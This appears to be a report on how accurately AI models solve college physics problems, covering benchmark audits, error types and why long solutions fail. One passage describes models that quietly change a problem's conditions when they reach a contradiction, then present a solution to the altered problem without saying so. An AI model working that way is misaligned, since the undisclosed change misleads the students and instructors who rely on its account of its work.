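| HLE-Physics | 47.0% → 72.8% | 31.8% → 51.1% | 24.3% → 38.8% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.5% → 84.2% | 45.0% → 60.7% | 27.5% → 54.6% |
| CritPt | 23.4% → 66.7% | 15.4% → 40.3% | 5.4% → 28.2% |

Without tools, Qwen3.8-27B, the smallest of the three models, still failed most attempts on two of the corrected benchmarks. Smaller models do make many errors of their own on problems this hard. Ansari and colleagues did not test smaller models on undergraduate problems, so the audit provides no corrected score for a college that wants to run one on its own computers.

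### How far to trust the counts

Student reviewers disagreed on 56 of the 196 cases that two of them reviewed. In 34 of these, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. The other 22 disagreements were about whether the model was at fault. Even if it was at fault in all 22, there would be at most 34 model errors among the 250 cases, or 14%. The influence of the preliminary AI review is harder to account for, because it could have led both reviewers to the same wrong conclusion.

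The reviewers examined every question on CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, but on the other benchmarks they did not look for wrong answers that the grader had marked right. The corrected scores could therefore be too high, because if the model matched a wrong reference answer, the question stayed in the set and counted as correct.

The corrected results may reflect this problem. The auditors found only one model error on UGPhysics, but in the later runs GPT-5.6 Sol failed all four attempts at five of the 82 remaining questions. They found no model errors on PRISM-Physics, but the model failed all four attempts at three of the 74 remaining questions. The original graders may have accepted some wrong answers, since UGPhysics, for example, ignores powers of ten in numerical answers. Alternatively, the new grader may have rejected some right answers, or the model may have answered differently. Ansari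 and colleagues looked for recurring mistakes in GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to 45 questions it still mostly missed, including these eight.

The 12 model errors are also a poor guide to how often a student would get a wrong answer, because on PHYBench and HLE-Physics the reviewers never saw a question that the model solved on its fifth attempt. The corrected mean@4 is a better guide. On UGPhysics, it implies that GPT-5.6 Sol fails about one attempt in 13 and Fable 5 about one in eight. Further attempts help little, as pass@4 is only 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 93% for Fable 5.

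Models may also have memorised some of the problems and solutions in UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics during training, because all three draw on public material. High scores on the original questions in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt make this less worrying, as does a later test on unpublished problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 research-level theoretical physics problems from specialists. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web access and 46 without. Some of the specialists had used AI tools on their solutions, so leaks are possible but unlikely to explain such a high score.

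Chandra and colleagues also found the same kind of benchmark error. They initially thought GPT-6 Astra had failed several more problems, but the specialists found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and the model's answers were right. Weaker models did much worse on the same problems. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 with web access and GLM 5.3 solved 21.

Ansari and colleagues excluded 549 of the 1,401 PRISM-Physics questions and 28 HLE-Physics questions from the audit because they depended on images. Models still have more trouble with figures than with text, so results for text questions could make them look more reliable than they are in a real course.

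### Other audits

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports similar problems. Experts corrected 31 of CritPt's 71 problem statements, or 44%, compared with the 38% of questions that the Yale specialists found flawed. Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% on Anthropic's corrected version, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 87.5% in the Yale audit. Anthropic was testing its own model and used another of its models as the grader, but Anthropic's corrections were separate from Yale's.

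The results for Humanity's Last Exam as a whole are less favourable to the models. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions, confirmed 668 as sound, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on the text questions, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on those where the question or the answer had been changed. It still failed almost half of these, which shows that an error in the benchmark can hide an error by the model.

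Zhai and colleagues also had particular difficulty with physics. Of the physics questions that failed their first check, they could confirm only 30% of the problem statements as valid, and they labelled most of the rest uncertain. The Yale reviewers had no "uncertain" label and had to assign every case to the model, the grader or the benchmark. They rejected 86 HLE-Physics questions, some of which Zhai and colleagues might have labelled uncertain.

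*SciCode-Verified* (Hu and Deng, 2026) corrected a scientific programming benchmark of research problems that require both theory and working code. After the corrections, the accuracy of twelve frontier models on whole problems rose from 9–27% to 69–92%. Of the flaws that had lowered scores, 78% could be found only with specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics.

Corrections make much less difference on some other tests. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an AI audit confirmed faults in 125 questions from a medical benchmark, but removing them raised each model's score by only two or three percentage points. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found no wrong answers in the key of CAOS, a 40-question test for introductory college statistics courses, but checked only the questions that at most one model answered correctly. A study of 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark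 in many subjects, found 63 wrong answer keys, about 1% of the total, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026).

Researchers often find errors in answer keys by looking for questions on which several models give the same answer, but it differs from the key. This helps them choose questions to review, but it doesn't prove the key wrong, because the models can all make the same mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry question on which four models all gave an energy per mole when the reference answer was per gram. Such shared errors occurred on about 2% of the questions tested.

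### What happens to claims based on uncorrected scores

Low scores on the uncorrected versions of these physics benchmarks are no longer good evidence that frontier models cannot solve hard physics problems, and they can also hide progress. *Is Physics Dead?* (2026), by Sous, who co-wrote the audit, reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both score about 32% on the uncorrected CritPt. Yet GPT-6 Astra solved almost all of the problems in *TheoPhysEval*.

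The faults found in the audit explain a much smaller share of older models' failures. On UGPhysics, o1-mini failed about half of the questions. In the Yale sample of 100, reviewers found 18 flawed questions and three right answers that the grader had rejected. If the whole benchmark is similar, these faults explain at most about 21 of every 50 failures by o1-mini, and the rest were the model's own errors. This estimate is rough because the original grader may have rejected more right answers and reviewers may have missed some flawed questions.

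The same applies to the two papers that Lee and colleagues cite as evidence that general-purpose models are unreliable. Ansari and colleagues did not audit the problems in either paper. Most of GPT-4's failures on JEEBench were real, since researchers found specific mistakes in its working. The best estimate is that current frontier models get roughly 88% to 92% of attempts right on text-based undergraduate physics.

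## The kinds of mistake models make

Solving a physics problem involves reading the text and any figure, deciding which objects and laws matter, writing equations, calculating, and stating the answer. Models make mistakes at every stage, and missing knowledge explains only some of these mistakes.

Before Pang and colleagues designed their formula-and-checklist system, two undergraduates with strong backgrounds in physics classified the errors in wrong answers to SciBench problems from *Fundamentals of Physics*. They used three classes: comprehension errors, where the model misunderstands the problem; knowledge deficiency, where it lacks a fact or formula it needs; and knowledge misapplication, where it uses relevant knowledge incorrectly. Pang and colleagues concluded that deficiency and misapplication were the main causes of error. All the answers came from GPT-3.5-turbo, which solved at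 most 29% of these problems with the prompts they examined, so the findings apply to a much weaker model than the ones students use now.

In the newer Yale audit, Ansari and colleagues corrected the six benchmarks, then examined the 45 questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. Thirty came from the specialist-written sets (14% of those questions) and 15 from the sets of ordinary exercises and exam problems (6%). They describe three recurring patterns: answering a related question instead of the one asked, overlooking cases that the question allows, and applying a valid result where it does not hold. They do not say how many of the 45 fit each pattern. In the examples they give, the model generally had the necessary knowledge of physics.

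### Reading the text

In one of Pang and colleagues' examples, the problem is to find how far from the start one can get using three displacements: 2.0 km east, 2.0 km at 30° north of east, and 1.0 km west. The solver may take them in any order and may reverse the second or the third. Reversing the third is best because all three then point roughly east. They add up to 2.0 + 1.73 + 1.0 = 4.73 km east and 1.0 km north, a distance of 4.8 km. GPT-3.5 added the three as given, which would give 2.9 km. Its method for adding vectors was right, but it did not use the option to reverse one.

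GPT-5.6 Sol still makes this kind of mistake occasionally. In a question about sodium light passing through two slits, it used a wavelength that the question had explicitly excluded in all four attempts. The rest of the derivation was right.

A single word in a question can also affect whether a model answers correctly. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) translated an Italian question about a reference frame fixed to a moving body. GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off answered correctly once in 30 attempts when the translation called the frame "comoving", and 80% of the time when the word was changed to "attached". The model had often taken "comoving" to mean a frame that matches the body's velocity only for an instant, which is how some treatments of special relativity use the term. Two Gemini models answered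 correctly every time with either word. The translation is partly at fault, but students can't be expected to know which synonym will lead a model to the wrong answer.

### Reading a figure

That question came from a 21-question multiple-choice test on relative motion in classical mechanics. Many of the other questions have hand-drawn figures. The test wasn't public when Tufino and colleagues ran their study in December 2025 and January 2026, so the models could not have memorised it. Each model answered every question 30 times from a screenshot. The researchers prompted it to describe the picture, then reason about the physics, then choose an answer, which let them see where a response first went wrong.

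| Test-taker | Reasoning setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | On (default) | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | On (default) | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 85.9% |
| 267 first-year physics students | – | 61.5% |

These are conceptual questions that need little or no calculation. They test how well a model can read a figure more than how well it can work through a long solution.

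In one question, a drone flies at right angles to the path of a boat, and the solver must compare the drone's speed as seen from the boat with its speed as seen from the shore. If the drone flies at 4 m/s and the boat moves at 3 m/s, a passenger on the boat sees the drone move at √(4² + 3²) = 5 m/s. The passenger sees the drone moving faster than someone on the shore does, whatever the two speeds are. About 84% of the students got this right. GPT-5.2 with reasoning off got it wrong in all 30 attempts, each time choosing the option that the answer depends on the numerical values. It had misread the drawing and described the drone as flying partly along the boat's direction, though its physics was correct for that arrangement.

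GPT-5.2's score on this question stayed near zero even at the medium and high reasoning settings. More reasoning did help when the mistake was in the physics. On a question about a pendulum in free fall, the model's score rose from 60% with reasoning off to 100% at both medium and high. On another question, it rose from 10% to 63% at medium, then fell to 50% at high.

When a model failed, it tended to choose the same wrong option repeatedly. Gemini 3 Pro chose the same wrong answer to one question in 87% of its attempts, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning off did so on another question in 93%. At most 43% of students chose the same wrong answer to any question. This comparison is a little unfair, because one model answering 30 times will be more consistent than 267 people. Still, a student who asks the model again to check a suspicious answer will often get the same wrong answer.

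The models also often preferred a different wrong option from the one most popular with students. According to Tufino and colleagues, this is because the models' errors come mainly from misreading drawings and wording, while the students' errors reflect conceptual difficulties. An instructor's list of common student misconceptions may therefore be a poor guide to a model's mistakes, even if it is very useful for giving students feedback.

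A model can misread a figure and still answer correctly. Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the drawing in 23 of 30 responses to a question about water in a sliding container, but it chose the right option every time because the misreading affected only one of the wrong options. Someone who asked for an explanation could have received a false description along with the correct answer. Two researchers first sorted 180 responses independently and disagreed about two of them; one researcher then did most of the sorting alone.

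Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *PhysUniBench*, replaced the figures in undergraduate physics questions with captions written by GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores went up, even when the captions were short. Replacing a picture with a description normally loses information, so the improvement suggests that the model could use spatial information better as text, although GPT-4o's captions may have included some hints.

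### Setting up the problem

Models can misread the physical situation a problem describes. In one problem, a compressed spring launches a positively charged ball along a horizontal track from A to B. The ball then slides down a quarter-circle arc into a region with a uniform electric field. One model began by placing B one radius lower than A, although the track between them is level. This error led to a negative value for the square of the ball's final speed, which is impossible.

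The model set the electric field to zero, which removed the contradiction but changed the problem. It then carried on without going back to look for the mistake, and its solution did not indicate that the problem had changed.

This case comes from *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026), which calls the behaviour "modeling drift". According to 科技行者's *当AI做物理题时，它悄悄改了题目* ("When AI does physics problems, it quietly changes the problem", 2026), the paper found related failures on CMT-Benchmark, one of the sets that the Yale team audited. When a derivation ran into a contradiction, models often added a conservation law that the problem had not given, which turned the problem into an easier, more familiar one. Each later step can be valid within the altered problem, so checking the steps individually may not reveal the error.

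The usual way of training reasoning models does little to prevent false premises, because it rewards any solution that happens to reach the correct final answer. The researchers instead train the model to write its solution in two blocks and reward each block separately.

The first block sets out the model's understanding of the problem. It lists the objects and their properties, the constraints and assumptions, a way of representing the situation (such as a coordinate system or a timeline), the equations, and a plan for each part of the question. A second language model extracts this information into a fixed format, and a program with fixed rules then scores it on three things:

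- whether the chosen laws include the right variables
- whether the equations connect through the right shared variables, so that the output of one can feed into the next
- whether the assumptions behind each equation are present, such as a smooth surface or a small angle

The second model's own ability in physics matters less when it is used only for extraction. 科技行者 reports that using a weaker model for this step did less harm than using one to judge whole solutions.

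The second block contains the solution steps as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, which another model translates into Python. Automatic tests then check whether the program obeys conservation laws and whether its intermediate results agree with the final answer. They also change the inputs slightly to check that the output changes correctly. For example, if the final speed should be proportional to the square root of the radius, increasing the radius by 10% should raise the speed by about 4.9%. A program that just contains the right final number would fail this test.

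The tests draw on 147 templates for physical laws, which the researchers match to each problem before training starts. The tests sometimes reject correct work. In one gas-cycle problem, the model counted work done on the gas as positive and the tests used the opposite sign convention, so the solution failed four of nine tests even though all its final answers were right. Many of the grader errors in the Yale audit had a similar cause.

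*Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar approach for problems with figures. The researchers first trained models on examples that describe the physical system before any calculation, then rewarded descriptions that satisfied a rubric. This consistently improved results on open-ended problems. Both papers support the view that models often go wrong before they start to calculate, but neither is evidence that a frontier model frequently alters the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol left the Yale audit's question about an electron's flight time unchanged and replied that the answer could not be determined.

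### Finding and applying the right law

Pang and colleagues' example of missing knowledge concerns a charged cylinder, 42 cm long and 12 cm in diameter. The electric field just above its curved surface is 2.3 N/C, and the task is to find the total charge. Gauss's law relates the field to the charge:

Q = ε₀EA,

where ε₀ is a constant, 8.85 × 10⁻¹² in standard units, and A is the area of the curved surface. This area is π × 0.12 × 0.42 = 0.158 m², so the charge is about 3.2 × 10⁻¹² C. GPT-3.5 wrote Q = ε₀E and left out the area. Its result is a charge per square metre, so checking the units would have exposed the mistake.

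The label is debatable, as is the similar one for GPT-4's errors on JEEBench. The model had learned that ε₀ links the field to the charge, and it may have learned the full law but written it incorrectly.

Their example of misapplied knowledge is clearer. Two thin spherical shells share a centre. The inner one has a radius of 10 cm and a charge of 4 C, and the outer one has a radius of 15 cm and a charge of 2 C. The problem is to find the electric field 12 cm from the centre, between the two shells.

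A uniformly charged shell produces no field inside itself. Outside, its field is the same as if all its charge were at the centre. The point at 12 cm is inside the outer shell and outside the inner one, so only the inner charge counts:

E = kQ/r² = (9 × 10⁹ × 4)/0.12² = 2.5 × 10¹² N/C.

GPT-3.5 used the same formula with the outer charge of 2 C and got a contribution of 1.25 × 10¹² N/C from a shell that contributes nothing. The formula and the value of k were correct, but the model didn't apply the condition that the point must lie outside the shell. Charges this large are unrealistic, but they don't affect the argument.

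A model may choose the wrong formula even when it has the right one. In another of Pang and colleagues' examples, a particle of mass m hits a stationary particle of mass 2m, and the collision loses as much kinetic energy as possible, so the particles move off together at a third of the first particle's original velocity. The model had already retrieved a formula for this type of collision, along with two for elastic collisions, which lose no kinetic energy. It chose one of the elastic formulas, under which the first particle would bounce back at a third of its original speed. A later review step caught the mistake.

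GPT-5.6 Sol made a subtler mistake of the same kind in a question about a projectile that explodes in flight. In all four attempts, it used the rule that the fragments' centre of mass continues along the original path, but applied it to the points where the fragments land, which is valid only if they land at the same time.

Suppose a projectile is moving horizontally at 10 m/s, 20 m above the ground, when it explodes into two equal pieces, one moving upwards at 15 m/s and the other downwards at the same speed. With gravity taken as 10 m/s², the lower piece lands after 1 second, 10 m further on, and the upper piece lands after 4 seconds, 40 m further on. The midpoint between them is 25 m away, but without the explosion the projectile would have landed after 2 seconds, 20 m away. The centre of mass follows the projectile's original path only until the first piece hits the ground.

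On a mathematical physics question, GPT-5.6 Sol took an extra minus sign from a published paper in three of its four attempts. The paper was correct, but the calculation in it was for a related quantity whose sign is different.

A solution can also be right for most cases and wrong for one that the question allows. In a question about electrons on a lattice, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted in all four attempts that the system was a superconductor. But the question allowed the hopping strength, which measures how easily electrons move between sites, to be zero. In that case the electrons cannot move, so the system cannot superconduct. In a research-level question, all four attempts left out the complex phase of certain parameters, which could change the sign of the result. One attempt explicitly assumed the parameters were real.

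### Calculating

The displacement problem also shows that a calculation can go wrong even when the solver chooses the right operation. GPT-3.5 wrote the components of the second displacement as 2.0·cos(30) and 2.0·sin(30). These are correct with the angle in degrees, but Python's standard trigonometric functions take radians, so the same expressions would give a displacement of about 0.3 km east and 2.0 km south instead of 1.7 km east and 1.0 km north. Writing a program removes most arithmetic mistakes, but it can introduce a unit mistake that raises no error.

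Calculation errors were GPT-4o's most common mistake in Wang, Su and colleagues' analysis. Physics experts, with help from an AI labelling tool, classified 212 of the model's wrong answers to open-ended mechanics questions. They found calculation errors in 61.8%, faulty logic in 17.9%, misunderstandings of the problem in 16.0% and missing knowledge in 12.7%. The figures add up to more than 100% because an answer could have two labels.

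Newer models make far fewer such mistakes on introductory problems, and none of the three patterns that Ansari and colleagues describe is a calculation error.

### Stating the answer

Some solutions go wrong only at the end. One question in the Yale audit asked for the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams that physicists use to calculate interactions between particles. A diagram's symmetry factor is the number of ways to rearrange it without changing it. In all four of its attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128, so the answer should have been 192. But each time it added their reciprocals, 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128, and got about 0.09.

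The model probably answered a more common question. Physicists divide each diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor, so they usually need the reciprocals.

GPT-5.2 with reasoning off rarely contradicted itself at this stage, but it did so on one question from Tufino and colleagues. They asked how an apple's fall looks to a passenger on a train that starts to accelerate just as the apple drops. The model correctly explained that the apple would appear to move in a straight line with constant acceleration. It then wrote that the apple must follow a parabola because it was a projectile, and chose the parabola as its answer.

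### How common each kind is

The largest count of error types comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CMPhysBench*. They tested 18 models on 520 condensed matter physics problems, which came from 17 textbooks and ranged from introductory undergraduate to advanced graduate level. The best model, Grok 4, solved about 29%. For each of the other models, the researchers gave GPT-4o the wrong answers along with the reference answers and asked it to choose one or more of eight error types for each wrong answer.

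| Model | Misused concept or physical model | Mathematical or logical error | Misunderstood the task | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 26% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 30% | 5% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 33% | 8% | 5% |
| o3 | 50% | 39% | 5% | 6% |

These percentages are shares of all the labels that a model's answers received, calculated from the published counts. The paper's discussion puts concept misuse below 35% for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the counts give a higher share for both.

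The largest category for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning was broken or incomplete output, which is not a physics error. It accounted for 172 of the model's 419 labels. The same model without extended reasoning had no labels of this kind. Many of the reasoning version's answers may have been cut off at the output length limit.

The labels may be unreliable. GPT-4o was a weak judge of these problems, since its own answers averaged only about 22 out of 100, even with partial credit. Some of the answers it labelled may also have been right, because nobody has audited this benchmark as the Yale team audited others.

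One published example shows how misleading an error label can be. The task is to find the average lifetime of a particle that decays into two identical lighter particles. o3's answer was four times too large, and GPT-4o labelled this a mathematical or logical error. But o3's working started from the wrong rule. Because the two lighter particles are identical, the amplitude (a quantity whose square determines the decay rate) is 2μ, where μ is the strength of the interaction. o3 used μ, which made the decay rate four times too small and therefore the lifetime four times too large. The rest of the calculation was correct. An expert would probably call this a physics mistake.

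"Misused concept" is also a very broad category. None of the eight error types is for missing knowledge, so this one covers both failing to learn a law and applying a learned law in the wrong place. The high figures in the table are therefore not evidence that models lack facts.

GPT-4o's results show how much these shares depend on the test. On graduate condensed matter problems, 69% of the labels given to its errors were for concept misuse. On undergraduate mechanics problems with figures, most of its wrong answers contained a calculation error, and only about one in eight showed missing knowledge. The two studies used different problems, categories and labellers, so neither result describes college physics in general, or STEM more broadly.

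### Which mistakes a supplied fact could repair

Supplying a fact is most likely to help when the model lacks one specific law or constant. Gauss's law with the area written in would probably have fixed the cylinder answer, and a note about identical particles would probably have fixed o3's lifetime answer. Supplying facts is now of limited use in introductory physics because small reasoning models already solve nearly all the text-only problems. It could help more in specialised subjects and with older or smaller models.

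When a model misapplies a law, the formula alone helps little. GPT-3.5 already had kQ/r² when it got the shells wrong. It also needed the rule that a shell produces no field inside itself, and it had to identify the point at 12 cm as inside the outer shell. A collection of formulas can state when each one applies, but the model still has to check those conditions against the problem. The collision example shows that it may not, and the borrowed minus sign shows that a correct source can cause an error.

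General facts cannot correct a misread figure, an ignored instruction, an altered condition or an answer to a different question, because the problem already contained the information the model needed. A text description could help with a misread figure. The other mistakes call for checking whether the solution keeps every given value the same, avoids physically impossible results and ends with the requested quantity.

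## Why long solutions fail when most single steps succeed

A model can get most steps right and still usually give a wrong final answer. This is partly because a small chance of error at each step adds up to a large chance of at least one error over a long solution.

### How small chances of error add up

Suppose a solution has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The first two steps are both right with probability p × p, and all n are right with probability pⁿ. If any mistake makes the final answer wrong, pⁿ is also the chance of a correct answer.

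The table applies this to a solution with 11 steps, a typical length for the university problems discussed below. The last column gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p, the solution to pⁿ = 0.5.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 11 right | Number of steps at which the chance falls to one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.09 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.31 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.57 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 69 |

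If every step has the same independent chance of success and the model never corrects a mistake, a model that is right 90% of the time at each step would fail more than two thirds of 11-step problems. At 99%, it would solve about nine out of ten. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) states these two assumptions and uses the same calculation to argue that small gains in step accuracy can greatly extend the length of task a model can complete.

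### Where the simple model fails

Models sometimes correct their mistakes. If a model repairs a share c of its errors, the chance that a step ends up wrong falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). With p = 0.90, a model that repairs half its errors has an effective step accuracy of 0.95 and solves 57% of 11-step problems instead of 31%. A model that repairs nine out of ten errors solves 90%. These gains are the reason to use checklists and other ways of catching errors before the end.

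Errors also tend to cluster, which makes average step accuracy a poor guide to how many problems a model solves. On 100 problems with 11 steps each, a model that misreads ten problems and gets every step of those wrong, but makes no other mistakes, has a step accuracy of 90% and solves 90 problems. A model that makes exactly one mistake in every problem has a step accuracy of 91% and solves none.

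Sinha and colleagues tested how accuracy changes over a long task that needs no outside knowledge or planning. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet when Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, had to answer without writing out its working, fewer than half of its runs were error-free after 15 turns. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have kept 86% of them error-free.

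To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than on the first turn, so length alone did some harm. Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that other studies have found that extra length alone lowers performance, even when the added text is blank space.

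Earlier errors had little effect on reasoning models. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their previous answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues also looked for the longest sum each frontier model could complete in a single response at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple model, GPT-5's result implies a step accuracy of about 99.99%.

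Adding numbers is much easier than physics, and a model can add them in any order, whereas each line of a derivation depends on earlier ones. But these results make it unlikely that reasoning models fail an 11-step problem simply because it is long, so some of the steps must be hard.

An early mistake can also go uncorrected because no later step conflicts with it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes this in AI agents that carry out long computer tasks. The agents reuse a faulty table or assumption, and when something goes wrong, they tend to fix the latest step without rechecking earlier ones. The result can be consistent but wrong, as in the physics solutions where a model changed the problem without noting it.

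### CFE-Bench

The most direct evidence about steps in college problems comes from *Classroom Final Exam* (CFE-Bench), which Gao and colleagues released in February 2026. Its 449 problems come from homework, quizzes and exams that university instructors posted on their course pages. Of these, 305 are text only and 144 include figures. Physics accounts for 173 and mathematics for 110. Most of the rest are from engineering, economics and computer science, with a few from chemistry, biology and statistics.

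Seventeen reviewers with graduate degrees spent 945 hours on the collection. They removed problems that were too easy and checked that each remaining problem had a definite answer. The researchers also dropped any problem with a figure that a solver could answer without the figure.

A problem counts as solved only if every required value is right. A language model extracts these values from the response and compares each one with the reference. On Gemini 3 Flash's answers to the text problems, this method agreed with human experts 98% of the time, versus 90% when the grading model compared two complete solutions. It accepted only one or two wrong answers, down from about 20 when comparing complete solutions. It also rejected about five right answers out of 305, too few to explain the low scores.

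| Model | Text only (305) | With figures (144) | All (449) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 48.6% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7% | 48.6% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.2% | 43.8% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.8% | 36.8% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 48.5% | 45.1% | 47.4% |
| Grok 4 | 47.5% | 29.2% | 41.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.7% | 9.7% | 16.5% |

The best overall score, 59.69%, is far below the roughly 90% that frontier models achieve on corrected undergraduate physics questions. The problems are harder, since the reviewers removed the easy ones, and the models are older than those in the Yale audit. The 16,000-token cap on reasoning may also have lowered the scores. Gao and colleagues do not say how often models reached it, but a model cut off midway through a derivation fails for a reason largely unrelated to its understanding of physics. However, the problems were already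 public, so some models may have seen the solutions during training, which could have raised their scores.

### Cutting a solution into steps

To find where models' solutions go wrong, Gao and colleagues divided each reference solution into units, which are sub-questions with answers that a grader can check. A language model proposed the division, and human reviewers checked that each sub-question was clear and each answer correct. The text problems average 10.7 units, and those with figures average 11.7.

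In one example, a wire joins two metal plates of area A, with a slightly conducting material of thickness s between the plates. At the start, electric charge is spread evenly through the material with density ρ₀. The task is to find the current i in the wire as this charge leaks away. E is the electric field at one plate, ρ is the charge density at time t, and σ and ε are constants of the material. The solution has 11 units, and the table combines some of them.

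| Unit | Sub-question, shortened | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write the total current per unit area at the plate | i/A = σE + ε dE/dt |
| 2 | Relate the field to the charge density with Gauss's law | E = ρs/(2ε) |
| 3 | Differentiate the result of unit 2 | dE/dt = (s/2ε) dρ/dt |
| 4–5 | Substitute into unit 1 and simplify | i/A = (σs/2ε)ρ + (s/2) dρ/dt |
| 6–7 | State how the charge density changes with time | ρ = ρ₀e^(−t/τ), where τ = ε/σ |
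| 8 | Differentiate the charge density | dρ/dt = −(σ/ε)ρ₀e^(−t/τ) |
| 9–10 | Substitute into unit 5 and combine the terms | i/A = 0 |
| 11 | State the current | i = 0 |

The two terms in unit 9 cancel exactly, so no current flows through the wire. If a solver lost the minus sign in unit 8, the terms would add instead, and the answer would be i = (σsρ₀A/ε)e^(−t/τ), even if every other line were correct.

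The units are uneven. The second requires a solver to apply Gauss's law to this arrangement, while the last just repeats the one before it, so no single value of p could describe all 11. The sub-questions also reveal much of the method, since a solver who is told to use Gauss's law and then differentiate no longer has to plan the solution.

### Testing the steps one at a time

The experiments used 126 text problems and about 70 problems with figures, all of which Gemini 3 Flash had failed. For each unit, the model received the original problem, all the earlier units with their answers, and the current sub-question, and it attempted the sub-question eight times. At most points in the text solutions, it answered correctly about 80% to 90% of the time. Accuracy was similar on problems with figures, with a few dips.

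Gao and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the ability to carry out single steps is not the main bottleneck. With 11 steps and an average accuracy of 80% to 90% per step, the model would get one or two steps per problem wrong, even when given the correct answers to all earlier steps. One error is enough to make the solution wrong. Many of these failures could come from a single hard step without changing the average accuracy.

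The lengths of the solutions are also evidence against a steady accumulation of small errors. Reference solutions averaged 10.9 units for the text problems that Gemini 3 Flash failed and about 10.6 for those it solved. If every unit carried the same risk of error, the gap should have been about two units. The problems with figures fit this equal-risk model better, averaging about 12.4 units for the failures and 11.0 for the successes.

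The model's solutions were 14% longer than the reference solutions on text problems and 18% longer on problems with figures. Gao and colleagues regard each extra step as another chance to make a mistake, but some of those steps may have been checks, which would make mistakes less likely.

### What happens when the model gets part of the solution

Gao and colleagues then asked Gemini 3 Flash for the final answer to the same problems, with different parts of the reference solution in the prompt. Again they ran each version eight times. They compared four kinds of help:

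- the opening units of the solution, with their answers
- the same opening units as sub-questions only
- a single unit with its answer
- a single sub-question with no answer

Sub-questions with answers helped more than sub-questions alone, whether or not the problem had a figure. The difference was greatest in the middle of the solution, where a step often has to combine several earlier results. One sub-question alone did little, but one with its answer helped nearly as much as a long list of sub-questions without answers.

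Another CFE-Bench problem helps show why one result can matter so much. A heavy block of mass M slides at speed v₀ towards a small puck of mass m, which is at rest a distance L from a wall. The puck then bounces rapidly between the block and the wall until it has pushed the block back. The collisions lose no energy, and the task is to find how close the block gets to the wall.

A solver could work through the collisions one by one, but there is a shortcut. Multiply the block's distance from the wall at a collision by the speed at which block and puck then move apart. This product is the same at every collision, and at the first one it is Lv₀. When the block is closest to the wall, it has practically stopped and the puck has all the energy, so the puck's speed is v₀√(M/m). The distance must therefore be

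Lv₀ / (v₀√(M/m)) = L√(m/M).

A hint to look for a quantity that stays constant would leave the solver to find the product. After that, only the last line of the solution remains.

Help given late in a solution can be almost the same as the answer. In the two-plate problem, anyone given the result of unit 10 already knows that the current is zero. Gains from help in the middle are more informative because the model still had substantial work to do.

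A faulty reference solution could produce the same pattern as a model error. If the reference had a sign error in unit 6, for example, the model would disagree with it only on that unit, and would reach the reference answer once the prompt supplied the faulty result. Nobody has independently audited CFE-Bench, although several instructors verified their own material. The Yale audit found flaws in 18 of 100 UGPhysics questions. At that rate, CFE-Bench would have about 80 faulty problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed only 181.

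The focus on failed problems matters less for comparing the four kinds of help, since all four were tested on the same set. But it means the model's step accuracy on college problems in general is probably higher than 80% to 90%. The results also come from only one model, from late 2025, with capped reasoning.

### What this means for curated knowledge

These experiments are good evidence that material checked by experts can correct a solution that would otherwise fail. Sub-questions outlining the solution helped less than the same sub-questions with their results filled in. An instructor who gives a model the steps of a difficult problem should therefore include the results. A single verified value could help nearly as much as a list of steps without results.

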